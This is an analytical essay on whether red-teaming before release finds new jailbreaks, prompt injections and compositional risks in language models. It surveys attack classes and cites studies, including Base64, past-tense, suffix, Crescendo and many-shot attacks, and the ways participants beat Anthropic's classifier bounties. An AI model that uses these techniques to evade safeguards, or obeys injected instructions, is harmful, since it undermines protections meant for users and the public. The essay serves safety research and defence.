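# Can red-teaming before release find new attacks and combined risks in AI systems?

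## What red-teaming before release is, and the case against relying on it

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its developer's consent, to find its weaknesses. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or a product built around one. The testers try to make the system do harm, such as helping with a weapon or leaking private data. They report which attacks worked, and the developer tries to fix the weaknesses before the public gets access.

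*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the 2023 US executive order on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says red-teaming has an advantage over benchmarks because a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, while a benchmark uses the same fixed questions for every model. But the report also warns that red-teaming "may fail to surface important classes of risks". Critics argue that testers find the kinds of weakness they already know and miss harms that appear only when harmless parts are combined.

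### The steps of an exercise

A red-teaming exercise begins with the choice of a target. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the experience of Microsoft's red team, distinguishes a bare model from a system that connects a model to mailboxes, databases and other software. Developers add safeguards to both, meaning anything intended to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests for malware. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes three layers of safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers, and detection of misuse after it happens. A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful, so it can stop a nerve gas recipe that the main model has already written.

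Red-teaming results depend on which version of a system the testers get, and the version tested before release usually differs slightly from the one released. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), point out that an early snapshot without safeguards shows what a model can do but not how the finished product will behave. Only the released system, with its policy enforcement and monitoring, fully matches what users encounter, and by then they are already using it.

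The developer also needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what skill and access, and to what end. One example is a scammer with an ordinary account and no programming skill who wants to steal pensioners' savings. Ahmad and colleagues ask, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?", and OpenAI picks testers to suit the answer, such as scientists for laboratory work.

Testers then start their attempts, many of which aim at a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Microsoft's testers found one in a model that accepts images. The model usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when the instructions were written inside an image. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked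 on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Another kind of attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant that summarises email might obey a line in a scammer's message and show the user a malicious link.

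Attacks that exploit weaknesses with a common cause belong to the same vulnerability class. For example, all attacks that succeed because a safeguard fails to recognise an encoded request form one class, however many encodings there are. A long list of successful attacks may therefore include little that is new. The least novel attacks are variants of known techniques, followed by recombinations of known techniques. The most novel belong to a new class or use an attack surface that a new feature has opened.

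Compositional risk is harm that arises from combining requests, models, tools or capabilities that each pass their tests alone. Microsoft's testers built a partial example when they connected a language model to ordinary speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, which gave them the basis for an automated scammer that could hold a conversation. The example is only partial because, although the speech programs are harmless by themselves, the language model had to be jailbroken first.

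A person or a model must then decide which attempts succeeded. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated scoring rule. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues had an AI model grade the replies to 20,812 attacks on a ten-point scale and counted six or more as a success. Attacks that came from instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the others succeeded 14.4% of the time. The attacker and the targets were the same in both groups, but the instructions also differed in other ways. If no attempt succeeds, as when a week of weapons questions gets only refusals, the exercise has a null result.

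Red-teaming leads to fixes. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, got past its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that merely look like the forbidden thing, and OpenAI strengthened the block before deployment. Developers also turn the attacks they find into repeatable tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then ran new rounds with automated attackers.

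The decision to release comes last. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had judged its Mythos class of models too dangerous for the public because of their skill at finding software flaws. In June 2026 it released one of them, Claude Fable 5, saying that new safeguards were enough to prevent misuse of those skills (Fortune, 2026). A researcher has since claimed to have defeated the safeguards, which Anthropic disputes (Kovacs, SecurityWeek).

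### From war games to chatbots

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. In Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the same colours in Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had teams probe the security of classified computer systems, and hired "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s. Microsoft established its AI red team in 2018.

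The first large exercises on language models date from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, automated the whole process: one language model wrote questions, the target chatbot replied, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When the researchers trained the attacking model to provoke offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%, but the model kept repeating one formula that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

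Later that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic described asking 324 crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly. They collected 38,961 attacks and had each worker rate the result from 0 to 4. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Reviewers who reread a sample of 1,000 attacks often disagreed about which had worked. Agreement was 0.32 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

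### The sceptical argument

Set out as premises, with the evidence for each, the case against relying on such exercises goes like this.

1. Testers search where they have a list or a memory. Red teams organise their attacks by published taxonomies, as *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes, and *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) calls the present workflow "library-driven". That paper offers an automated replacement, yet its case study of 674 attacks drew on three attack types and five ways of transforming a request, which is a faster trip through a list. Shortage of time narrows the search further. Feffer and colleagues found in 2024 that some testers on the clock kept returning to whichever risk area gave harmful outputs most easily.

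2. Developers train their fixes on what testers found. OpenAI, for one, improved its safeguards' coverage of universal jailbreaks that its own automated red-teaming had turned up. A fix of that kind may hold against the old attack and fail against its successor. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) is at least consistent with this: fixed disguises for harmful requests had almost stopped working on the two models, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt as they go.

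3. Attackers have more time and more numbers. Crowdworkers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and the longest efforts they found ran for six or seven months. After release, anyone with an account can try for as long as the model stays available, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handmade jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums.

4. Combinations grow faster than tests. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations of two or more. Each further tool roughly doubles the total, so a team that meant to test every combination would have to double its budget to keep up with one addition.

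5. A clean result therefore covers known classes of attack only.

The best-known critics make only part of this case. The phrase "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but protect little, entered the debate through a 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues. They examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what a team should report. Developers often did not describe their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether a problem had gone away. All six exercises exposed harmful or risky behaviour, and none led a developer to withhold the model, though the sample stops at the start of 2024. Feffer and colleagues suspect that incentives are the reason, since an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, and an external team that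 would recommend it has no power to impose it.

They argue that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on theatre, though they accept that companies may do effective work in private. They also report that in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This finding is in tension with the premise about lists.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way to question a plan, but in AI has shrunk to a search for flaws in a finished model. They want it to start when a company first asks whether it needs an AI system at all and to continue until the system is retired. They argue that some weaknesses emerge only when several AI agents coordinate, or when a system adapts to its users and surroundings, so testing the model alone cannot reveal them. Their argument is the strongest support for the premise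 about combined risks, but the paper gives no count of emergent failures that narrower testing missed. They also concede that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically.

The number of attackers and the growth of combinations are good reasons to think that much will stay untested, but they don't show whether what testers find is new. Only the premise about lists and memories is relevant to that, and it is a generalisation about habits, which skilled people sometimes break.

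### The argument for testing anyway

Red-teamers have found new attacks and risks. Testers of the speech feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o discovered that the model would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's voice, a risk that came with the feature. In 2022, Anthropic's staff were informally testing their models and found that a model would drop its restraint if they asked it to play a malevolent character. Microsoft's team regards this kind of work as the main difference between red-teaming and benchmarking, because a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team has to work out what harm a model's new ability, such as greater powers of persuasion, would cause.

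A new attack also often reuses old parts. One Microsoft operation combined reconnaissance in a little-used language, a prompt injection and the system's own ability to run code to extract private user data. In another, on an AI product that processes video, the weak point was an outdated software component with a familiar type of flaw. A team with a good library of known attacks can find attacks that are not in it by combining the entries. This only partly answers the premise about lists, because combining known parts produces new attacks but no new parts. The growing number of combinations also limits how many of them a team can try.

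Fixes may also protect against attacks other than the ones that prompted them. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for OpenAI's models, reports that training raised robustness above 50% on whole classes of attack that the researchers had kept out of the training. At that level, a good share of those attacks may still have worked.

The remaining argument against relying on red-teaming is that no system is foolproof. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this principle from computer security, along with the aim of making an attack require more resources than it is worth. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. They hope that prompt injection can be contained like the buffer overflow, a software flaw of the early 2000s that engineers have largely controlled but not eliminated. Their final lesson is that the work "will never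 be complete". *Red-teaming*, a practitioner's newsletter essay, makes a similar case based on limited time. A team that spends its hours on one kind of web attack learns nothing about whether the model will build a phishing site, and a team that covers both learns less about each. The essay still calls the practice essential, because it is one of the few ways to turn "unknown unknowns" into known ones.

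This testimony should carry weight because it comes from people who do the work, but it is weaker as measurement. Microsoft's paper draws on more than 80 operations up to October 2024 and presents five as case studies. It does not count how many operations found something new, or how many flaws attackers later found in the same products.

### Three different claims

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that red-teaming can find new attacks and risks, that it reliably finds them, and that it can show none are left.

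One sound example is enough to show that red-teaming can find something new. The imitated voice and the visual synonyms are both good candidates, and neither Feffer and colleagues nor Majumdar and colleagues deny that such finds occur. The remaining question is how strictly to define "new".

Hardly anyone who has done this testing claims it can show that no faults remain. Perez and colleagues warned against treating their method as a way to "perfectly and exhaustively" find every oversight. Ganguli and colleagues called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". Feffer and colleagues (2026) add that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean benchmark result can be strong evidence about frequent harms but not, at any feasible benchmark size, about very rare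 ones. Companies still tend to make a milder version of the claim at release, when they declare their safeguards sufficient. Safeguards can be sufficient even if some faults remain, but judging whether they are requires an estimate of what remains, which a list of repaired faults does not provide.

Reliability is hard to measure because it is the share of all new attacks that testers found before release, and the total includes attacks that outsiders discovered later and those that nobody has discovered yet. Success stories cover only the attacks that testers found. One case is too few to estimate this share, but Anthropic's 2022 exercise is a rare one in which some of the missed attacks are also known. Its 324 paid testers recorded 38,961 attacks, none of which asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on computer code. The testers also missed role-playing attacks,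 a class that a few of the company's own staff found by informal probing.

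## How to tell whether an attack is new

Novelty depends on what testers already know. The role-playing attacks that Anthropic's staff found in 2022 were new to the company. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) notes that by April 2023 the most popular attacks on one jailbreak-sharing website relied on role play. A tester who found another role-playing attack that month had therefore found a variant. To support a claim of novelty, a team needs a dated list of known techniques. It should write the list before testing starts, because a team that writes it afterwards can make almost any find look new.

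Whether an attack counts as new depends as much on how detailed the list of known attacks is as on the list's date. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry body that makes AI benchmarks, sorts jailbreaks that use a single message into 17 mechanisms. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sort prompt injection into six classes, which they divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. An attack can easily match none of the 131 sub-techniques and still belong to one of the six classes.

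### The four levels and the evidence for each

| Level | What differs from the list | Evidence that places an attack here |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Wording, language, encoding or topic | It breaks the same assumption as a listed technique, and a fix aimed at that assumption stops both |
| Recombination | The arrangement of listed techniques | Every part is on the list, and success falls when testers remove a part |
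| New vulnerability class | The assumption that the attack breaks | No listed technique describes how it works, and it needs a different kind of fix |
| New attack surface | The feature that lets the attack in | It fails when testers switch the feature off or use a version without it |

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a workable rule for variants of prompt injection. Two attacks are the same technique, even if their wording differs, when they break out of the surrounding text in the same way, gain the same kind of privilege, attempt the same actions and return their results by the same route.

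An attack that combines known techniques should be tested with parts removed to show which ones it needs. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined three familiar techniques against gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. One technique alone worked in one of seven categories of harm. Adding a second raised that to five, and adding the third, an expert persona, did not raise it further, so the effective attack had only two parts. The reported rise from 14.3% to 71.4% is a rough measure because there were only seven categories, but comparing the attack with and without each added technique is the right procedure.

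A new class of attack has to meet a higher standard. Damianakis and Psounis set four conditions: the attack works through a mechanism that no existing class covers, nobody can restate it as a technique within an existing class, it recurs in at least three independent sources or incidents, and it needs its own kind of defence. A red team that has just found an unprecedented attack can't meet the third condition because nobody else has reported it, so before release the team can only propose a new class.

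The fourth level overlaps with the others, since an old technique may arrive through a new feature. Damianakis and Psounis leave the delivery route out of their scheme and treat poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned memories as new channels for familiar attacks. Yet they examined 13 public incidents and found that the method of delivery was what mattered in many of them. A developer who has to protect a channel that no filter covered has a new problem, even if the attack text is old. Testers should record the surface and the technique separately and use the higher level as the headline.

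### Two causes that predicted new attacks

In 2023, most lists of jailbreaks were collections of tricks from social media. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes that would explain why the tricks worked and help researchers find new ones.

They called the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make the first two aims conflict with the third. One attack instructs the model to open its reply with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. This worked on 22% of test requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% when the researchers changed the opening to a plain greeting.

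The second cause, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, but its safety training had probably included few requests in that form. The weakness appeared with the ability to read Base64. A Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of requests to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not understand the question.

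Wei and colleagues tested the two ideas with 30 methods, most derived from the two causes. They tried the methods on 32 harmful requests, made up of all 16 examples from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. The developers had used such requests to guide safety training. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. The best combination of methods succeeded on 94% with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. For each request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The researchers then tried their three best attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

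The 100% figure allows the attacker 28 tries and counts any reply on the topic, accurate or not. It is still strong evidence that training a model to refuse particular requests did not protect it against new ways of making them. Results for Claude v1.3 also suggest this. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role play, and every role-playing attack on it failed, but other attacks succeeded.

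The causes predict where attacks will work, but not which specific attacks will work. One cause covers anything the model can read that its safety training did not cover, and a request can be disguised that way in endless ways. Wei and colleagues also inferred the causes without access to the training data, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as a hypothesis that needs refining. The hypothesis has held up well, though. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) gathered 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. Experts were still getting results from a class of attack that Wei and colleagues had described three years earlier.

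### Four historical attacks, placed on the levels

Past-tense rewording is a variant of a known attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did these things in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. It complied with 57% after one rewording of each, and at least once for 88% when given 20 rewordings. The attack broke the assumption that a model which refuses a request in one tense will refuse it in another. But rewording was already a known technique, the cause was the known problem of mismatched generalisation, and the usual remedy worked. After further training on past-tense examples, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo went from complying with 74% of the reworded requests to none, although its refusals of harmless borderline requests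 rose from 3% to 22%. The attack doesn't belong at a higher level just because the result was surprising, given that refusal training tends to carry over from one language to another. The surprise shows that testers had a poor idea of how far their fixes reached.

It is harder to tell whether optimised suffixes are a new attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that appends a string, often gibberish, to a harmful request and improves the string by trial. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *y* an agreeing opening to the reply, the program looks for the *s* that minimises −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*), which makes the agreeing opening as likely as possible. The search requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers ran it on open models. The resulting strings also worked on closed models,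 with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

Zou and colleagues call this a new class of attack, but they also write that its elements had "existed in very similar forms in the literature" and attribute its success to combining them, so by their own account it is a recombination. The case is borderline because the classification depends on which attacks the list of known attacks covers. The search methods came from older research on fooling machine-learning systems. A list of chatbot jailbreaks would have lacked them, so the suffixes would look like a new class when compared with that list.

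An attack's level is a poor guide to its danger. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared two attacks on GPT-4o using the same automated grader. Rewording requests in the past tense succeeded on 65% of them, while suffixes that other researchers had optimised on an open model succeeded on 1%. On the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, both attacks succeeded on 47% of requests.

Multi-turn escalation is the strongest candidate for a new class of attack. In Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), the attacker opens with an innocent question and then builds on the model's own answers until it produces something it would have refused at the start. This broke the assumption that a safeguard can judge each message by itself. No single message contains a disguised request for a filter to decode, so the defence has to follow the whole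 conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested automated Crescendo attacks on a model trained with "circuit breakers", which are meant to interrupt harmful output as it forms. An AI grader scored 54.2% of the attacks as successes, though the researchers found that such graders did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

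Crescendo was an early multi-turn attack, but probably not the first. Russinovich and colleagues cite earlier ones, and Wei and colleagues had listed multi-round attacks as an open question in 2023. Damianakis and Psounis would deny that multi-turn attacks are a separate class. They classify them under commitment, the persuasion tactic of winning a small agreement before asking for a larger one, and treat the spread over several turns as a method of delivery. But one of their own conditions for a separate class is the need for a different defence, so the case for a separate class seems stronger, at least for jailbreaks.

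Many-shot attacks belong to the fourth level. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explains that this became feasible when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about the length of an essay to that of several novels. The attack broke the assumption that a longer context window is a harmless improvement. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, reports that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five invented exchanges and worked consistently with 256. Shortening the window would stop it, which is the evidence required for the fourth level. The technique was a variant, since other researchers had already studied short versions.

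Testers could have predicted this attack. Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply follows *Cn*<sup>−α</sup> + *K*, where *n* is the number of invented exchanges, *C* sets the starting point, α the speed of the decline and *K* the floor. A team that had measured the curve on short prompts could have estimated the length at which the attack would start to work before anyone released a model with a context window that long. The formula also explains why ordinary safety training did less than hoped. The training made a harmful reply less likely when the prompt held few or no invented exchanges, but it did not slow the decline in negative log-probability as exchanges were added, so attackers only needed longer prompts. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61%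 to 2%.

### Are later attacks made of earlier parts?

At least three of these four attacks reused published ideas. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues argue more generally that new jailbreaks are "largely recombinations of adversarial skills from previous attacks".

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* draws on 32 attack papers from November 2022 to November 2024. An automated pipeline compared harmful requests with their jailbroken versions and extracted the skills used to turn one into the other, such as presenting a request as academic research. A language model wrote the descriptions of these skills. According to the paper's project page, the pipeline extracted 16,901 skills, many of them near-duplicates.

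The researchers then compressed the skills using sparse dictionary learning, which finds a small set of basic elements and approximates each item as a weighted sum of a few of them. This produced about 397 elements, which the researchers call primitives. To test whether old primitives could account for new attacks, they built the dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct the skills in later ones. On average, a later skill needed five to seven primitives. A score for how well the primitives explained unseen skills rose as the researchers added more attacks to the dictionary, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, apparently out of 5. Dabas and colleagues read the plateau as a sign that novelty is running out.

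They also built a defence from the idea, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, which trains a model on many combinations of primitives instead of on separate known attacks. On two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, they report that it substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, while refusals of harmless requests stayed low. The trained open model resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini. Covering more skills and training on deeper combinations both helped in a way that adding more data did not.

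The cut-off date makes this a fairer test than sorting old attacks into categories after the fact, and the training result is useful whether or not the theory is right. However, the later attacks come from only about three months, when their inventors had been reading much the same papers as everyone else. If the scale does run to 5, the plateau below the maximum may also mean that old skills don't capture everything in new attacks. A new class of attack would begin in the part those skills miss.

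### Does a tester who knows the parts find the whole?

An attack made entirely of known primitives can still be hard to find, because there are so many possible combinations. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397 and about 290 trillion ways to choose seven, without counting differences in wording or order. Dabas and colleagues needed five to seven primitives to rebuild a single skill, and an attack may use several skills. The number of combinations also weakens the reconstruction result, because some set of primitives will resemble almost any description. A good control would be to reconstruct skills unrelated to jailbreaks, such as tips for writing a cover letter, and compare the scores.

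Testers choose which attacks to try, and in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps compared with random search. Their organisation, FAR.AI, collected 67 known techniques, which yield more than 100 million distinct attacks even under strict limits on how they can be combined. They tested each of four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

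| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the parts was enough to find working attacks against the two weaker models. Random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at a cost of about $58. The experts did far better, but mostly by further exploiting weaknesses that random search had already found. The two zeros are harder to interpret. If the random sample was representative, finding no working attacks in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 working attacks out of 100 million.

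The search may be easier for prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and found that 77% used only one or two of their six classes, and that a few pairs accounted for most combinations. They suggest that red teams work through the classes one by one, though they have not tested whether that is faster. The templates reflect what benchmark makers thought to write, so the rare pairs may be ones nobody has tried. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* treats such gaps as hypotheses for a red team to test, which is probably the best use of a list of attack classes.

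The history of optimised suffixes shows that a team can know all the components of an attack and still miss it. Other researchers had already tried to break language models with automatic searches, and some reported that they could not do so reliably. When Zou and colleagues tested AutoPrompt, the closest earlier method, it succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 88% for their own method. The main difference was that AutoPrompt considered replacements at only one position in the string at each step, while the new method considered every position. A careful tester who tried AutoPrompt could reasonably have concluded that automatic search was not worth pursuing.

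A written description of a skill leaves out such details. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which converts jailbreak papers into reusable tests, notes that the conversion has to preserve what access a method needs, how it searches and how it uses the earlier conversation. "Escalate gradually" describes Crescendo fairly, but a tester also needs to know which of the model's answers to build on. Descriptions may also group attacks wrongly. For *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), Kang, Dabas and colleagues fed 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers to a small open model, Mistral-7B, and recorded its internal activity. Attacks from differently named families often landed close together. This supports the view that there are fewer kinds of attack than names for them, but it also suggests that text is an unreliable guide to which attacks are the same. The overlap appears in a two-dimensional plot of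 data with many more dimensions, so some attacks that look close together may be far apart in the full data. Choosing safety-training examples by internal activity helped modestly. With 100 examples, the model refused 498 of 2,000 attacks, compared with 461 when the researchers chose the examples at random.

Optimised attacks are the hardest to list in a dictionary. An entry could read "append an optimised string", but the string doesn't exist until someone searches for it against a particular model. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that supervise language models, excludes such attacks from its taxonomy for this reason, and Timm and colleagues exclude every method that adapts to its target. Adaptive attacks were behind most of the remaining successes in the 2026 study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so the evidence that recombining old parts is enough is weakest for the attacks that matter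 most against well-defended models. Developers of automated attackers seem to accept that recombination has limits, since *RedDarwin* (2026) has one procedure for combining old skills and another for discovering new ones.

### Combined techniques and combined harms

Recombination, in this sense, means keeping the harmful request fixed and combining ways of getting it past the safeguards. Timm and colleagues build their tests this way, with one harmful goal inside each combination of techniques. In compositional risk, the harm itself comes from the combination, and there may be no jailbreak. Suppose a fraudster asks one assistant for a list of a hospital's suppliers, a second for a polite notice of changed bank details, and a third for help with sending letters in bulk. Each request is ordinary office work and every safeguard works as designed, but the fraudster can use the answers together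 to commit invoice fraud. A longer list of jailbreak techniques would not help a tester find this kind of risk.

A reviewer can tell the two apart by looking at each reply separately. A successful Crescendo attack ends with a reply that contains the forbidden material, and a reviewer who saw only that reply would object to it. The invoice case has no such reply. Some attacks are borderline, such as the Salami Attack, which *Paper2Skill* describes as a chain of low-risk inputs that build up a harmful intent. It is a jailbreak technique if the chain ends in an answer that the model should have refused, and compositional risk if the harm exists only once someone combines the harmless answers.

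## What was found after systems had been red-teamed

If testing before release catches most new attacks, outsiders should find few afterwards. Checking this requires knowing how hard testers tried and what other people later found in the same system. Anthropic has published the hours, number of participants and rules for several of its exercises, so most of the cases here are its own. It also wrote many of the accounts and had a commercial interest in the results.

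### The first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples. Staff write a set of rules, the "constitution", about what a model may discuss. The rules might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and replies, and Anthropic translates, paraphrases and disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the reply as the main model writes it and can stop it partway.

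Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they find. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system worked and gave them two months to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak could earn its finder $15,000, but it had to produce answers to all ten questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

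Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions, even at half detail. Nine reports answered more than six questions at half detail, and none answered more than five at full detail. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest one and only four answered the hardest. Many of the best reports owed their scores to weaknesses in the grading. Some participants worded a question so innocently that the reply contained little harmful material, and others drew out very long replies that scored well because of their length.

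Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak reported through the bounty to a programming error in the code around the classifiers. The classifiers worked, but after one flagged a reply, the software kept releasing up to 128 tokens, or word fragments.

The null result applied to a prototype that was too strict to release for ordinary use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

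### The public challenge

Anthropic then built a version that people could use. Its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the model without classifiers. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack this version, using eight questions about chemical weapons.

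The system held for five days, but four participants got answers to all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and a second borderline, because the participant who found the second had to feed the model parts of its last answer and adapt the method for other questions. The other two participants used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which ran both bounties. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

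The challenge took about 3,700 hours, probably less than the bounty that had found nothing, so extra effort does not explain the different result. But the new version blocked far fewer requests, and the questions and most of the conditions were different. An automated grader also told participants how each attempt had scored, whereas for most of the earlier bounty participants had one retry after feedback. Any of these changes could have made the difference. At the least, the prototype's null result did not carry over to the more usable version.

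The winning techniques were already known. Anthropic lists ciphers and other encodings, role play, replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words, and prompt injection. Participants in the earlier bounty had tried encodings, role play and prompt injection. Sharma and colleagues had also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. The universal jailbreak was therefore probably a variant or a recombination of known techniques, though neither Anthropic nor HackerOne describes it in enough detail to tell which.

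Severity is harder to judge. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four winners each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Even after getting seven answers, they needed at least three more hours for the eighth. A criminal would also have no grader and could check an answer only by following its instructions in a laboratory. The report adds that jailbroken answers contained less detail than an unguarded model's. Its figures show this for seven of the eight questions, but on the other the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Participants also tended to move on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores may understate what a persistent attacker could get.

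### What Anthropic expected after deployment

In the same safeguards report, published in May 2025, Anthropic argued for using newer classifiers on released models. It warned that these might be weaker than the ones used in the challenge, because they were smaller and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests. Further red-teaming had found several more jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for them.

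Much of the case rested on fixing weaknesses quickly. Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty by date and had a language model write variations on the earlier half. After training on these variations, the classifiers let through 0.53% of the later attacks, down from 11%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, although deployment could take days. The retraining also raised false alarms on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Because both halves of the data came from the same programme, the experiment shows that a fix can stop attacks similar to known ones, but it is weaker evidence that a fix can stop a new class of attack.

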